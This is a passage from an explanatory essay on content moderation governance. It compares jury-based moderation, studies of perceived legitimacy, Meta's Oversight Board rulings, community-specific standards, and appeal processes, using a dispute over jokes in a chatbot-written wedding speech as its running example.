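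The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. If $p_k$ is the number of seats that group $k$ holds now and $p_k^*$ the number in the new jury, it minimises

$$\sum_k (p_k - p_k^*)^2$$

while keeping twelve jurors and requiring the opposite result. In the example, moving three of the nine seats to the other group produces an even split, and moving a fourth reverses the verdict. A developer who learns that one seat would be enough has good reason to treat the case as close.

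Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and could compare 16 of the results with the original dataset. On average, the moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times their share of the dataset and non-binary jurors 31.5 times theirs. These juries changed 14% of the verdicts. The choice of jurors therefore affects decisions in practice, but this result doesn't show that the new verdicts were better.

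Anna can at least see who holds the seats and argue for a different mix. But she can't persuade the jurors, because they are only predictions of how real people would judge the speech, and those people have never read it. Someone also has to decide which groups matter. In one scenario in the paper, a community reserves four of the twelve seats for the group that a post concerns. For the speech, this would give people of the groom's nationality more influence than most random samples would, but the other eight jurors could still outvote them.

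### Which decision-makers people accept

An authority has *perceived legitimacy* if the people subject to its decisions accept its right to make them, whether or not it deserves that acceptance. Without perceived legitimacy, many users will regard even a careful decision as censorship or neglect.

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, tested how much the perceived legitimacy of a moderation decision depends on who makes it. They collected 58 Facebook posts that might count as hate speech, incitement to violence or misinformation, then chose nine that divided opinion in a preliminary survey. Each of 93 US Facebook users saw four of the nine, along with a decision to keep or remove each post. The survey attributed the four decisions to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users, but the researchers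 had assigned both the outcomes and the decision-makers at random. Participants then answered five questions about matters such as trust and fairness, for a total score between 5 and 25.

The expert panel scored about 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 higher than the jury, although the researchers had expected juries to do best. The panel's 1.0-point lead over the contractor could have been due to chance. Many participants worried that jurors would apply their own opinions or that nobody would vet them properly.

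Whether people agreed with the decision mattered far more than who made it. The estimated gap between those who most disagreed and those who most agreed was 7.4 points, about four times the largest gap between decision-makers.

The result for juries seems to conflict with Fan and Zhang's, but Fan and Zhang's participants had served on a jury, while participants in this study had only read a short description of one. This study also had a small sample, and its participants saw only one decision from each source.

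In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans to imagine disagreeing with a decision about whether a post was harmfully misleading, then to rate the legitimacy of different decision-makers from 1 to 7.

| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 30 nationally representative people who pass a knowledge test and discuss the post | 4.2 |
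| Three experts on the subject, without discussion | 4.2 |
| Three nationally representative people, without a test or discussion | 3.4 |
| Three users of the platform, without a test or discussion | 3.2 |
| An algorithm | 3.0 |
| The head of the company | 2.8 |
| A coin flip | 2.8 |

A jury of ordinary people can seem as legitimate as experts if it is large, qualified and able to discuss the case. Increasing its size from 30 to 3,000 people did not make it seem more legitimate. Republicans rated the best juries above the best expert panels and Democrats did the opposite, so no choice will satisfy everyone equally.

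The results may not carry over to toxicity, where it is harder to say who counts as an expert.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, is a group of outside experts that reviews some of the company's decisions about posts. Users can appeal to it after exhausting Meta's own appeals, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board accepts only a tiny fraction of these cases and favours difficult ones that could affect many people. A small panel prepares each full decision, and a majority of the Board must approve it.

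Meta has to follow the Board's verdict on the post unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject recommendations to change its rules. The Board publishes its reasons and usually describes any disagreement among its members. Under its charter, earlier decisions are highly persuasive in similar cases, but they bind the Board less strictly than precedent binds many courts.

In April 2025 the Oversight Board ruled on two videos that Meta had left online. One showed a woman confronting a transgender woman for using a women's bathroom, and the other showed a transgender girl winning a race. Both posts misgendered the transgender person in the video. A majority of the Board agreed with Meta, reasoning that access to bathrooms and sports is a subject of public debate and that the link between these posts and harm was too weak to justify removing them. The decision settled what Meta should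 do with the videos, but people who consider misgendering an attack have no reason to change their minds just because the majority weighed free expression more heavily.

An earlier case, from 2021, led to a clearer rule. The Board reviewed Facebook's removal of a meme about the Turkish government's denial of the Armenian Genocide. The meme showed a figure with a Turkish flag for a face, sweating over two buttons, one for the claim that the genocide was a lie and the other for the claim that the victims deserved it. The Board ordered Facebook to restore the meme and recommended that it publish the satire exception it already used internally. Facebook later added the exception to its public rules, so users who made similar jokes could cite it in an appeal.

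Pan and colleagues point out that the Board's many lawyers and judges influence how it reasons and what it considers within its powers. They also warn that experts may choose a middle course in controversial cases to protect their own standing.

### Several standards within common limits

If Anna and Ben disagree about values, perhaps they don't need the same verdict. The argument for several standards goes like this:

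1. Some disagreements about toxicity come from different values.
2. A single standard then forces some people to live by values they reject.
3. Sometimes a text reaches only people who have chosen a different standard, so allowing that standard costs others little.
4. Communities or users should therefore be able to choose their own standards, within limits that protect everyone else.

A comedy forum could let its chatbot write jokes about nationalities, while a school could forbid them. Neither could allow threats against a real person. OpenAI's levels of authority work somewhat like this, since developers and users can change many defaults but not the root rules.

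The third step fails when a text spreads beyond its original audience. A member of the comedy forum can copy a joke and send it to a stranger within seconds. A working paper on platform democracy from Harvard's Belfer Center similarly argues that letting each user control what they see doesn't solve the problems that sensational or divisive content causes for a whole community, and may make them worse. A user who filters out jokes about his nationality still lives among people who have read them.

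Minorities within a group also need protection. If the comedy forum has one Polish member and everyone else votes for jokes about Poles, telling her to leave would put the whole burden of their choice on her. A floor, meaning a minimum level of protection that no group can vote away, could prohibit abuse aimed at her personally and let her block jokes about Poles from her own screen, though she may reasonably want more.

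Anna and Ben could then repeat their original dispute, with Anna arguing that stereotypes about a guest's nationality violate the common limits and Ben arguing that they don't. Common limits may still be easier to agree on than a complete standard, because they only have to cover the worst content. But "never demean people for their nationality" would fail as a common limit for the same reason it didn't settle the dispute over the wedding speech.

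A widely used model also needs a default, because most people who ask for a speech won't have chosen a standard, and the model still has to write either the jokes or something milder. If few people change the setting, whoever chooses the default decides most cases. A developer could ask new users to choose between "strict" and "relaxed", but somebody would still have to decide which jokes about late dinners each setting allows.

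### One accountable decision-maker

These difficulties are a reason to let one body decide and take responsibility for the results. A company can apply the same policy everywhere and change it quickly after a mistake. Users also know whom to blame, whereas with a jury the company can blame the jurors and each juror can blame the other eleven. The company built the chatbot and profits from it, so it seems fair to hold the company responsible for what the chatbot writes.

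Meta's internal standards for chatbots are evidence both for and against this. Meta removed the passages on romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them, and it could hardly have responded so quickly if it had left the decision to thousands of independent communities. But Meta isn't very accountable if outsiders have to rely on a news agency to learn its rules.

The head of a company received a low rating in the survey by Martel and colleagues, which suggests that people object to one executive's power even when they know whom to blame. However, a single decision-maker doesn't have to be one person, and the survey didn't ask about a company that publishes its reasons and lets outsiders review them.

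The company could also keep the final decision but ask a jury for advice. If it rejected the advice, it would have to publicly explain why. This would suit the participants in Fan and Zhang's study who didn't want juries to bind the platform, though others would probably see it as a way for the company to appear to listen to juries while ignoring them.

### Reasons, appeal and revision

Perhaps people who lose can accept a verdict if they get reasons, a chance to appeal, and a way to change the rule later. Pan and colleagues cite research on courts and other authorities in which people saw decisions as more legitimate when the authority took time to explain them. People also saw a procedure as fairer when they could express their views, whatever the outcome. Knowing about a right to appeal could help too, even among people who never used it.

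Pan and colleagues' own results give some reason to doubt that a better procedure makes losing easier to accept. If it did, disagreement with the outcome should have lowered the expert panel's ratings less than the others', but they found no significant difference of this kind. However, participants received no explanation beyond a brief label for the type of violation, and nobody could appeal. The experiment shows that calling a panel "expert" does little to help people accept a decision they disagree with, but it leaves open whether giving them good reasons would help.

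A direct test would randomly assign people who disagree with a verdict to receive the verdict alone, the verdict with reasons, or the verdict with reasons and a real chance to appeal. Researchers could then ask them separately whether they now agree with the verdict and whether they accept the decision-maker's right to decide. Researchers should also follow the same people through several losses, because someone may accept one well-explained loss when she expects to win other cases, but stop accepting such losses after ten of them.

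How much each safeguard helps Anna depends on why she lost. If the company wrongly assumed that every guest had agreed to the jokes, she could see the mistake in its reasons, and an appeal could correct it. If the company knew the facts but gave more weight to the groom's wishes, an appeal to people with the same priorities would probably fail. She would have to persuade them to revise the policy, and she might reasonably doubt the process if people who share her view never win.

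Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of a good procedure. A company could reject every appeal and still make some users feel better with sympathetic explanations, so it should publish how often appeals succeed and which rules it changes because of them. Conversely, a man who wants to threaten his neighbour may never accept a refusal, but that is no reason to help him.

Even reasons that console nobody can still guide whoever decides the next case, as Caputo notes of judges.

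Mistaken judgements are more urgent to correct when a chatbot makes them. Buyl and colleagues contrast courts, where precedents develop gradually and judges can correct them along the way, with AI models, which can repeat the same judgement across millions of conversations as soon as a company releases them. A mistaken rule about wedding jokes could affect thousands of speeches before the first appeal succeeds. If the company takes a month to admit that it was wrong, the correction will help later users but not the groom's friend who needs his speech by Saturday.
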